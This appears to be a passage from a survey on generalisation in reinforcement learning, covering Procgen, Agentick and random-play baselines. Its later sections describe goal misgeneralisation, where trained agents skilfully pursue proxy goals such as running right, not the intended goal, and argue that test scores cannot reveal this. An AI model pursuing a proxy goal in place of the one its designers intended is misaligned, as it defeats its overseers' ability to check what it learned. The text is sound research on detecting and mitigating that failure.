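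|---|---|---|
| One | No purely seed-based test in the survey | The agent can learn from a single example what holds for all the levels |
| A small set | Procgen | The agent has learned more than the answers to its training levels |
| Nearly all, with a few held out | MiniGrid (grid worlds), the NetHack Learning Environment (a dungeon game) | The agent can cope with a constant supply of new levels |

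Kirk and colleagues think that training on a single level is probably too hard to be a useful test. An experiment by Cobbe and colleagues suggests one reason. In each of eight Procgen games, they picked one difficult level and trained an agent on it for 200 million steps. The agent's average return was zero in all eight because it almost never found a reward by chance, so it had nothing to generalise from. When there are many training levels, some are easy enough for the agent to succeed by luck and start learning.

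Holding out a few levels is the weakest of the three tests. Kirk and colleagues think it checks little more than whether an agent has memorised its training levels. They still recommend it as the standard for all of reinforcement learning, because the older custom of testing agents on their training levels does not check for memorisation at all.

Kirk and colleagues' main objection is that a researcher can't easily tell why an agent failed. The standard agent in the maze game failed to find the cheese in 44% of new mazes. It may have had trouble with large mazes, unfamiliar artwork or distant cheese, and the overall score is the same in each case. Adding training levels would probably help, but it would add more maze sizes, artwork and cheese positions all at once. They conclude that a purely generated test hampers research on any particular weakness, and prefer designs that combine a generator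 with settings the researcher controls.

Besides the easy and hard versions of Procgen's games, Cobbe and colleagues provide variants of several games in which the agent needs memory. In most of these variants, the world is larger and the agent also sees less of it, so a drop in score could come from either change. A researcher could also train an agent on easy levels and test it on hard ones, but the two versions differ in too many ways to show which difference caused a drop in score.

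Despite this objection, a broad test still has two uses. It can detect memorisation, which requires only a training set of known size and some unseen levels. The CoinRun results showed memorisation convincingly without isolating any factor. A broad test can also compare learning methods under equal conditions. The competition's organisers could rank ten teams on twenty games without knowing what made any level hard, and a method that does well on all of them is a reasonable first choice for a new game of the same kind.

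Such a ranking still does little to explain why one method beats another. A method can improve its average by learning to ignore irrelevant colours, as IDAAC apparently did in BigFish, without getting better at mazes. Results for each game reveal more than the average, but the games differ in so many ways that comparing them is a poor substitute for a controlled comparison.

### Procgen in recent research

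The competition scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use Procgen. Its most challenging games for generalisation are the maze game and Heist, in which locks block the way through a maze, according to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025). The paper reports that, until one recent result, methods had done only slightly better than a random walk on these two games. A good average over all sixteen games can hide a failure on these two, which seem closest to route planning.

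Recent scores are hard to compare because researchers run the test in different ways. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the original easy version, training on levels 0 to 199 and testing on levels from 200 onwards. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 100 easy and 100 hard levels of each game, but its main table gives returns on those same 200 levels, so readers cannot tell from it whether the agents memorised them.

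*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses 20 levels per game and lets the agent attempt each one eight times. The 160 attempts average out the agent's randomness, but they still cover only 20 levels. For a score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 30 points for a single game. The inequality is conservative and the true error will often be smaller, but differences of a few points on one game mean very little in a test of this size.

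Researchers have also used Procgen to test a learning rule that people did not design. Google DeepMind's project page *disco rl* describes a program that discovered a rule for training agents by practising on 57 Atari games. The researchers then tried the rule on Procgen, which had played no part in the discovery. As in the competition, this tests whether a way of learning works on new games, since the rule still has to train an agent on each game before that agent is scored.

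### Agentick

Newer tests often give trained game-playing agents and language models the same generated tasks. *Agentick* (Berseth and colleagues, 2026) presents 37 tasks set in grid worlds, including mazes, sliding puzzles and herding sheep. Each task has four difficulty settings, and each setting has 25 fixed test seeds, which makes 3,700 episodes per agent. Another 2,000 seeds per setting are available for training. The program can show the same situation in five formats, including a picture, a grid of text characters and a description in English. Scores run from 0 for random moves to 1 for a reference program written to solve the task.

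The best overall score was 0.447, from Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model further trained on 250,000 examples of the reference programs' moves. GPT-5 mini, with no training on the tasks, scored 0.309, and PPO agents that learned from pictures scored 0.287. The largest commercial models were too expensive to test, so these results do not indicate what the strongest current systems can do. The next table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent succeeded, with the six task categories weighted equally.

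| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the tasks | 64.7 | 46.7 | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| PPO | 60.6 | 27.7 | 16.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4 | 33.2 | 22.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no training on the tasks | 44.5 | 25.9 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

The difficulty settings give researchers more control than a seed alone, and success falls at every step for every agent. But each setting changes several things together, such as the size of the grid, the number of objects and the time limit, so we cannot tell from the table which of them lowers success. The researchers trained a separate PPO agent for every task at every difficulty, 148 in all. The fall in PPO success from 61% to 10% therefore shows that the harder settings are harder to learn, but not that skill acquired on easy levels fails to carry over to hard ones, because no PPO agent was trained on easy levels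 and then tested on hard ones.

With 25 levels per setting, Agentick measures overall performance much more precisely than performance on one task. If the fixed seeds can be treated as random draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2 percentage points for the success rate over all 3,700 episodes, but 27 points for one task at one difficulty. Some differences between models are clear even with a 27-point margin on each score. In the hard setting of a task about managing energy supplies, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 76% of episodes and GPT-5 mini in 12%.

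The test seeds are public so that anyone can reproduce a result, but a developer could also use them to generate the test levels and tune an agent to those levels. The 2020 competition made this much harder by keeping four games secret.

Agentick also has a category of three tasks labelled "generalization", in which an agent must infer a rule from demonstrations, adapt when the maze changes, or cope with unreliable observations. GPT-5 mini scored highest in this category, at 0.437 compared with 0.350 for the trained version of Qwen3.5-4B, but the trained model led in four of the other five. Berseth and colleagues caution that they grouped the tasks for convenience and that the categories are not a validated classification of abilities. Still, training on the reference programs' moves seems to have helped least where the agent must work out something new during the episode.

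## What does a score on unseen levels measure?

A generalisation gap close to zero can mean that an agent has mastered a game or that it has learned nothing, since random play also produces almost no gap. Cobbe and colleagues found that in some Procgen games the gap was small only because the agents played the training levels poorly too.

The return on unseen levels is also hard to interpret on its own. In Heist, where a successful robbery scores 10 points and a failure scores 0, an agent that presses buttons at random averages about 3, which could be mistaken for modest competence.

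### Comparing agents with random play

In a September 2026 preprint, Keshari recommends that researchers measure the random floor whenever they report a gap. The floor is the return of an agent that picks uniformly at random from Procgen's 15 actions, measured on the same levels and with the same procedure as the trained agent. Measuring it takes a few minutes.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, using the easy version, and tested them on 100 unseen levels of each. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the standard 25 million. For each game, three agents used the usual IMPALA network and three used a variant that combines coarse and fine views of the picture. Every agent played 384 episodes on each set of levels, and the random agent played on the same draws of levels. The table shows the average returns. "Sampled" means that the agent drew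 each action from its policy's probabilities, and the last column shows the results when it always took its most probable action.

| Game | Random floor, unseen levels | Sampled, training levels | Sampled, unseen levels | Most probable action, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.12 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 24.10 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 4.40 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
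| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.74 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 7.48 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.69 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 4.42 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

When the agents sample their actions, the gap between training and unseen levels is almost zero in both StarPilot and CoinRun. In StarPilot, the agents scored eleven times the random floor on unseen levels, so what they learned carried over well. In CoinRun, they reached the coin in about 57% of both training and unseen levels, compared with 33% of unseen levels for random play, so the gap is small because they hadn't learned much that could fail to carry over.

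With a correction for testing eight games at once, the sampled returns on unseen levels were clearly above the floor in five games. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive, partly because the two networks performed very differently. In Heist, the trained agents completed about 29% of unseen levels, compared with about 32% for random play, a difference well within the margin of error.

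Longer training improved the Heist agents only on the levels they practised. After 25 million steps, they averaged 6.94 on training levels, where random play scored 3.54, and 3.00 on unseen levels, where random play scored 3.15. The 3.94-point gap between the agents' averages shows that they did worse on unseen levels, but the random-play scores are needed to see that none of their advantage over random play carried over.

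The floor also changes how the games compare. FruitBot's gap after 25 million steps was 5.92 points, larger than Heist's. But the FruitBot agents beat random play by 29.3 points on training levels and 23.6 on unseen ones, so they kept about 80% of their advantage.

Comparisons between learning methods can go wrong in the same way. In the longer Heist runs, the gap between training and unseen returns was 3.41 with the modified network and 4.47 with the usual one, a difference too large to be due to chance. This does not by itself show that the modified network generalises better, because the unseen returns were both close to the floor, at about 3.3 and 2.7, and about a third of the difference in gaps came from the modified network's lower score on training levels.

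### Two ways to choose an action

The tester must decide how to choose an action from a policy's probabilities. Sampling draws an action at random according to those probabilities, while the greedy rule always takes the most probable action. The two rules lead to nearly the same play if the policy usually puts 99% on one action, but can lead to very different play if it spreads its probabilities widely.

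In Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the greedy rule. The floor was 1.17, and all six agents scored above it with sampling and below it with the greedy rule. A researcher who tested only greedy play would conclude that the agents were worse than random.

One possible reason is that several of Procgen's actions do the same thing. Miner has three actions that move left and three that move right. If a policy gives 20% probability to each rightward action and 25% to moving up, an agent that samples its actions moves right 60% of the time, but one that always takes the most probable action moves up. Keshari tested this explanation by adding the probabilities of equivalent actions and choosing the group with the highest total. In Miner, this changed the kind of move on 38% of steps, but the return did not improve. Split probabilities are therefore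 unlikely to be the main cause, although the grouping was only approximate.

Repetition is the more likely cause. An agent without memory that always takes its most probable action repeats the same action whenever it sees the same image. If that action changes nothing, such as pushing against a wall, the agent is stuck until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions will eventually try something else. Keshari considers this kind of explanation plausible but did not isolate it in an experiment.

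Sampling doesn't always produce higher scores than greedy play. In FruitBot, all six agents scored higher with the greedy rule, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other. The choice of rule also affects the gap. After 8 million steps, the Heist gap was 1.54 with sampling and 0.71 with greedy play. The smaller gap doesn't indicate better generalisation, because the greedy agents scored below the floor on both sets of levels.

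Keshari then examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see which rule researchers use. Eleven test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained by PPO or similar methods. Only two of the eleven set this rule deliberately, while the other nine inherit it from a default setting or from the training code.

Six of the eleven projects report a running average over recent episodes, recorded while the agent is still training. This score combines results from several versions of the agent, so it does not exactly measure the performance of any one version. However, all six projects measure training and unseen levels in the same way, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong.

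A policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities over actions, is an unreliable substitute for the random floor, although an agent that has learned little tends to have high entropy. With thresholds that Keshari chose, entropy raised doubts about six of the eight games, but the sampled agents were clearly better than random play in four of those six. Between a third and two thirds of the measured spread was among actions with identical effects, which is no evidence of whether the agent knows what to do.

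These results come from one independent researcher and cover half of Procgen's games. Most of the agents had little training and played poorly, and Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards, which probably made some of them weaker. The longer runs covered only three games and also raised the number of copies of the game running at once from 16 to 256. Each update then used sixteen times as much play, and the number of updates fell from about 1,950 to 380, so the effect of longer training cannot be separated from the effect of larger batches. A graph by Cobbe and colleagues gives the Heist result some outside support, since Keshari reads its final score on unseen levels as about 2, which is also no better than random play.

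### A stricter reference

Random moves are a weak baseline. Procgen's normalised scores use a stricter one, setting zero at the return of the agent trained on blank images. That agent can't see the level, but it can still learn which actions tend to earn reward. In CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right, it presumably learns to favour running right and jumping. It reaches the coin in about half the levels, while Keshari's random agent reached it in a third.

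The blind agent scores higher than random play on unseen levels in all eight of Keshari's games, and in Dodgeball the conclusion depends on which of the two the trained agents are compared with. The trained agents averaged 1.09 on unseen levels, clearly more than the 0.47 from random play but less than the blind agent's 1.5. The published blind scores appear to be rounded to the nearest half point, so the trained agents may not be worse than the blind one, but their score is no evidence that they learned to use what they saw.

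On the normalised scale, the Heist agents with longer training scored 0.53 on training levels and −0.08 on unseen ones. The top of the scale in Heist and the maze game is the maximum score the rules allow. In StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical maximum was unclear, it is the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion steps.

A tester can use the random floor to correct for test levels that happen to be easier than the training levels, because it is measured on both sets. The blind score can't be used this way because it is a fixed number for each game. In Heist, random play scored 0.39 points more on the training levels than on the unseen ones. That difference could be luck, but it is too large to ignore when gaps are only a point or two. The blind agent reveals habits that score points without any attention to the level. Neither reference would reveal that a mouse finds the cheese by following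 the wall, because the mouse has to see the wall to do that.

### Failing without misreading the level

An agent may score well above both references on unseen levels and still fall far short of its training score. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent can recognise much of what the new levels have in common with the old ones and still score badly because it has not learned what to do when it is wrong. The shortfall alone therefore does not establish that the agent failed to recognise what the levels share.

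They demonstrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten kinds it is. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. The agent trains on 10,000 pictures by deep Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

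The agent learns the right answers for the training pictures, so it never needs a second guess on them. If its first answer on a new picture is wrong, it repeats that answer until the episode ends, because the picture has not changed and the agent has no memory of having been wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues then let the same agent make its usual first guess and choose at random afterwards. Its training score stayed the same and its score on new pictures rose, although it recognised clothing no better than before. Another version, which used a separately trained classifier and tried the labels from most to least likely, also scored higher on new pictures than the original agent.

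A small example shows how much the guessing rule can matter. Suppose that, given everything the agent has learned, a blurry picture is a shirt with probability 9/14, a coat with probability 4/14 and a dress with probability 1/14. Write $p_y$ for the probability that the true label is $y$, and $\pi_y$ for the probability that an agent without memory guesses $y$ on each attempt. If the label is $y$, the agent needs $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average, and all but the last are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

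$$W=\sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{\pi_y}-1\right)$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another cannot help, so $p_y/\pi_y^2$ must be the same for every label. The best policy without memory therefore guesses each label with probability proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. Here the square roots are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the agent should guess "shirt" half the time, "coat" a third of the time and "dress" a sixth of the time.

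| Guessing rule | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely label, stopping after 20 guesses | 7.1 |
| All three labels equally often | 2.0 |
| Each label as often as it is likely to be right | 2.0 |
| In proportion to the square roots | 1.6 |
| Most likely label first, then the next, without repeats | 0.4 |

The last four figures assume no limit on the number of guesses. Always choosing the most likely label is the best rule if only one guess counts, and it is right 64% of the time. In the repeated game, it does worse than choosing among the three labels at random. An agent that eliminates wrong labels does far better with the same knowledge of clothing.

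Ghosh and colleagues extend the argument to levels in general. A finite set of training levels is consistent with many different accounts of how the game works elsewhere. Let $D$ be everything the agent experienced in training, and let $M$ be one complete account that fits it, with probability $P(M \mid D)$. If the probabilities are well chosen to begin with, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ at test time is

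$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the return the policy would get if $M$ were true. From the agent's point of view, each test episode draws one of these accounts and does not reveal which. The researchers call this situation an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. "Epistemic" indicates that the obstacle is the agent's lack of knowledge. The picture may show the whole maze, but an agent that is unsure how to read it is in much the same position as one that cannot see all of it.

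The best policy for such a test may be one that training would never produce. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map or look through the enclosure windows, and looking works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map more than 5% of the time, in which case looking through the windows would work better.

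Sometimes the best policy is not the best under any single account. Suppose a game with two buttons has two equally likely accounts. Under one, the left button adds 1 point and the right button subtracts 2, and under the other the effects are reversed. Pressing either button loses half a point on average, so an agent that cannot tell which account is true should press neither, even though under each account one of the buttons is better than doing nothing.

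Making an agent more random on every level doesn't solve the problem, because the right amount of hedging depends on how uncertain the agent is about the level it is playing. In Miner, as in the guessing game, random choices keep an agent from repeating itself. But when Keshari's Miner agents used the greedy rule, they scored only 1.21 even on their own training levels, compared with 1.24 for random play. Uncertainty about new levels can't explain that failure, and insufficient training is at least part of the cause.

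Ghosh and colleagues built a method called LEEP to test their theory on Procgen. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the 200 training levels and penalises each policy for differing from a combined one. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, so an action that is likely under only one policy still has a good chance of being tried. LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels of the maze game, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on unseen mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not.

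These results fit the theory, but we can't tell from them how much of PPO's gap comes from failing to hedge. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO in the maze game, though by less than LEEP. Combining several networks may improve both how well the agent reads a level and how it acts when it is unsure, and the final scores don't separate the two effects.

### Exploration as another explanation

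An agent can cope with an unfamiliar level by searching it, and searching seems to carry over to new levels far better than seeking the reward does. Zisselman and colleagues trained networks on 200 mazes. The network that learned to visit as many places as possible had a generalisation gap of 1.7%, while one that learned to reach the cheese had a gap of 38.8%. In Jumper, the gaps were 8.5% and 27.5%. They argue that seeking the reward produces specific behaviour that an agent can memorise, whereas exploration is more varied and so harder to memorise.

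Their combined agent completed 83% of unseen mazes, compared with the previous best of 66%, and 74% of unseen Heist levels. The Heist levels must therefore have enough in common for an agent to learn something useful from 200 of them, even though Keshari's agents did no better than random play. But as in the maze game, some of the combined agent's success in Heist comes from searching.

Exploration during training can also change the score on unseen levels. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach another corner along the same edge. In the test, it starts in a third corner, with the same goal. The agent stores a separate estimate for every square and action, so it cannot recognise that two squares are similar.

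The researchers compared two agents that explored differently. One occasionally made a random move, and the other favoured moves it had tried less often. Both quickly learned the best route from the training corner, but only the second reliably learned the best route from the test corner. The first failed when it had too little experience of that part of the grid, as it often did, since neither agent could recognise any structure.

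Jiang and colleagues then built EDE, which trains several value estimates side by side and explores where they disagree. On unseen Procgen levels, its median score was almost three times that of the method it was based on. They also added EDE to an existing agent for Crafter, a generated survival game, changing only how the agent explored. Its score rose from 4.3% to 11.7%. Crafter generates a new world for every episode and has no separate set of unseen levels, so that result concerns learning from varied levels.

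The grid example has a weakness as a model of Procgen. An agent that starts in the training corner can walk to the test corner, so a thorough explorer has already practised on the test squares. *Explore-Go* (2024) makes this objection, arguing that Jiang and colleagues' reasoning applies mainly to situations the agent could have reached in training. In a new maze, the agent sees images that it could not have seen in the training mazes, however long it explored them.

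Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain how exploration could help even then. In their example, an agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross-shaped world and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that practises only the best routes sees each colour paired with a single correct move, so it can learn to choose its move by colour. An agent that explores sees every arm against every colour. Colour then no longer predicts the correct move, so the agent has to use its position, which will still work against a white background it has never seen.

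In this example, exploring in training gives the agent a better grasp of the task, while exploring in the test helps an agent that has not grasped it. Extra exploration in training may also make the agent's estimates of future return less accurate. This happened when Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to the training data in a game of four connected rooms, although the agent did slightly better on unseen levels. They got a larger improvement by having the agent explore at the start of each training episode and then learn to reach the goal from wherever it ended up. This method improved scores on unseen levels with several learning algorithms, including PPO, mostly in games where the aim is to reach a particular place or position. Weltevrede and colleagues say that their experiments don't fully isolate the trade-off between wider experience and accurate estimates.

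## Do agents that pass unseen levels pursue the intended goal?

The best CoinRun agents reached the coin in about 98% of unseen levels, but they could have done so just by running to the right-hand end. Researchers have since tested this by moving the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) report the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In this kind of failure, an agent keeps its skills on altered levels but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. The proxy coincided with the intended goal on the training levels but no longer does on the altered ones. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has a different problem, which is that it has lost its skills.

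The word "goal" describes behaviour here. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes a goal to an agent if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not its network contains a representation of it. To count a failure as goal misgeneralisation, the paper also requires that the agent could achieve the intended goal on the altered levels with a little extra training, so that a lack of ability can't explain the failure.

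### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with the coin in its usual place by the right-hand wall. They then put the coin at a random reachable spot in each test level. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and found that the coin had almost no influence. Their agents earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not, across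 ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. These agents had nearly 100 million levels to train on, so a shortage of levels does not explain the result.

A raw success rate on moved coins can overstate how well an agent pursues the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline, a program that ignores the screen and chooses randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, collected it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.63 points is too large to be luck. But the trained agent is also better at avoiding monsters and lava, and Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that it collects more coins because it survives to pass more of them. They also show the agent repeatedly jumping against the right-hand wall with the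 coin in view behind the agent.

Running right and going to the wall are also different goals, although an agent pursuing either would behave the same way in ordinary levels. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent continued through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to update the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on them. The policy and the critic therefore learned different proxies for the coin in the same training run.

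### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran three more experiments on altered Procgen games. The table lists the goals in each of the four experiments and the change that separated those goals.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Training levels | Altered levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Move right | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Go to the top right corner | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place |
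| Maze with a line | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | One yellow line | One red line and one yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests |

In the cheese experiment, the mouse ignored the moved cheese and found its way through new mazes to the top right corner. That takes skill at solving mazes, so a test that counted only how often the mouse reached the cheese would understate what the agent had learned.

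In the keys and chests game, an adaptation of Heist, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Keys were scarce in the training levels, so collecting every key was good play. In the altered levels half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that show how many keys it is carrying. The altered levels contained the same kinds of objects as the training levels, only in different proportions.

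In the line experiment, the agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This result is harder to call a failure, because the agent had only seen yellow lines and nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines.

One way to test whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all is to check whether its behaviour is more probable if it is trying to reach some goal or if it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. In a trial on constructed routes through a grid, routes that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while routes that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised path had a probability of 0.07. The method separates these two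 kinds of failure in a small grid, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games, where researchers have to judge from behaviour.

### Which proxy an agent picks up

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced the gem result to image shrinking rather than to a general preference in such networks for colour over shape. Shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made the line disappear about half the time, and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stay visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random starting weights and training levels.

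Most of these agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The researchers trace this to the way computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow object shows up in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either one, and which it uses is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the green channel can still detect a green line, but one that relies on the red channel can't. In a regression, the agents' preferences between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between the gem and the red line, so something else was also involved.

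Two agents trained by the same procedure can do equally well on the task they practised and still go to different objects when the situation changes. In another batch of 512 agents, all trained on white lines, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found exactly one that was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who trains three or four agents would probably never see such a case.

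Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents in generated mazes to reach an object such as a red cross, in most cases followed by further training on a second object. Then they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in the training had rewarded a choice between objects, so the agents might have chosen haphazardly. To check, the researchers gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and assumed that

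$$P(\text{agent chooses } A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the rest 89.73% of the time, so the agents' untrained choices come close to a consistent ranking.

Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them. Such an agent can do well on unseen levels of its latest task while keeping a preference from the earlier one, because a maze with a single object does not reveal the preference. Brown and Young also built a model with a few parameters that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model's accuracy suggests that proxy goals may be partly predictable, at least in small mazes with a dozen training objects.

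### Why more levels cannot reveal the fault

Suppose that on every level a generator can make, the best ways of reaching the end of the level are also the best ways of getting the coin. An agent that pursues the end perfectly then gets the same return on each level as one that pursues the coin perfectly. Their average scores are equal on any set of training or test levels, however large, so neither the test score nor the generalisation gap can show which of the two goals an agent pursues.

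*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises this argument. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, and the training method may produce any capable agent that does best in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The problem also arises outside games. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method for training several models that perform similarly on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data, and concludes that tests on familiar data are not a reliable way to choose between them.

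Two goals that differ on a few levels are nearly as hard to tell apart. Call a level separating if pursuing the proxy goal there costs reward, and let $\alpha$ be the share of separating levels that the generator makes. Let $d$ be the average loss on such a level, with returns scaled to run from 0 to 1. If both agents are otherwise perfect, their average scores differ by

$$R(\pi_{\text{intended}})-R(\pi_{\text{proxy}})=\alpha d\le\alpha$$

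If 2% of levels separate the proxy from the intended goal, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most 2 points out of 100. It would lose about 0.9 points if it picked up moved coins by accident as often as Armstrong and colleagues' baseline did. A test of 1,000 levels has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so it can easily miss either loss.

About 4,600 levels would reduce the margin to 2 points, but a slightly lower score could also mean that the agent has trouble with long jumps. Testing only on separating levels is much more efficient. With 100 of them, the margin is 13.6 points, while an agent that follows the proxy loses about 45 points if it collects coins by accident and up to 100 if it never does.

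### Are the altered levels a fair test?

A defender of Procgen can reply that the benchmark was not designed to test agents on levels where the coin has been moved. Langosco and colleagues themselves describe the suite as built to study generalisation within the training distribution. An agent that has only ever found coins at the right-hand end of a level has no evidence that the goal is the coin rather than the end, so preferring the end is a reasonable guess.

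This reply is right that the score on unseen levels is a valid estimate of how well the agent does on that generator's levels, and moving the coin does not change that. But by the same reasoning, the score lets a researcher say only that the agent completes CoinRun levels, not that it has learned to collect coins. People usually mean the second claim when they say that an agent has learned the game.

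When the coin is moved, the agent runs, jumps and dodges as well as before, and in many levels it passes close to the coin. It has most of the skills the intended goal requires, so a missing skill is not a convincing explanation for its failure.

The other experiments are less directly relevant to Procgen as researchers normally use it. In the ordinary maze game the cheese can be anywhere, so an agent that always went to the top right corner would do badly on the standard test. Langosco and colleagues had to change the training levels to produce that proxy, and they did the same for the line and the keys. Of the four games, only CoinRun has the ambiguity in its published form. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to show the fault, and so are weak evidence of how common it is.

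One example from Shah and colleagues makes the problem look less contrived. An agent collects apples in a grid world while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, then let it play for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. The level generator was the same as in training, and only the length of play had changed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this fault.

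The other example uses an agent that a different team had built for its own purposes. In a three-dimensional world with generated obstacles, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it can learn by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random play, even though it could observe the penalty it received for each wrong visit.

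### Training on levels that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to include training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the share of test levels in which the agent ran past it, and more randomisation helped further. So a share of levels too small to noticeably affect a test score can still change what an agent learns. Two per cent of the 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels, and the agent trains for 200 million steps.

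Training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy need not cover every case. Shah and colleagues trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and these agents then found coins wherever they were. In the maze, however, when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

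The 2% figure is therefore not a general rule, and a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so the theorem assumes that it stops at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the share of separating levels is no larger than $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the proxy on every level meets this condition. Training can therefore stop at such a policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

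One study trained agents in three generated grid worlds and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first, a maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A version of keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third, the cheese usually lies on a dish and the proxy is to go to the dish, and 1% was enough.

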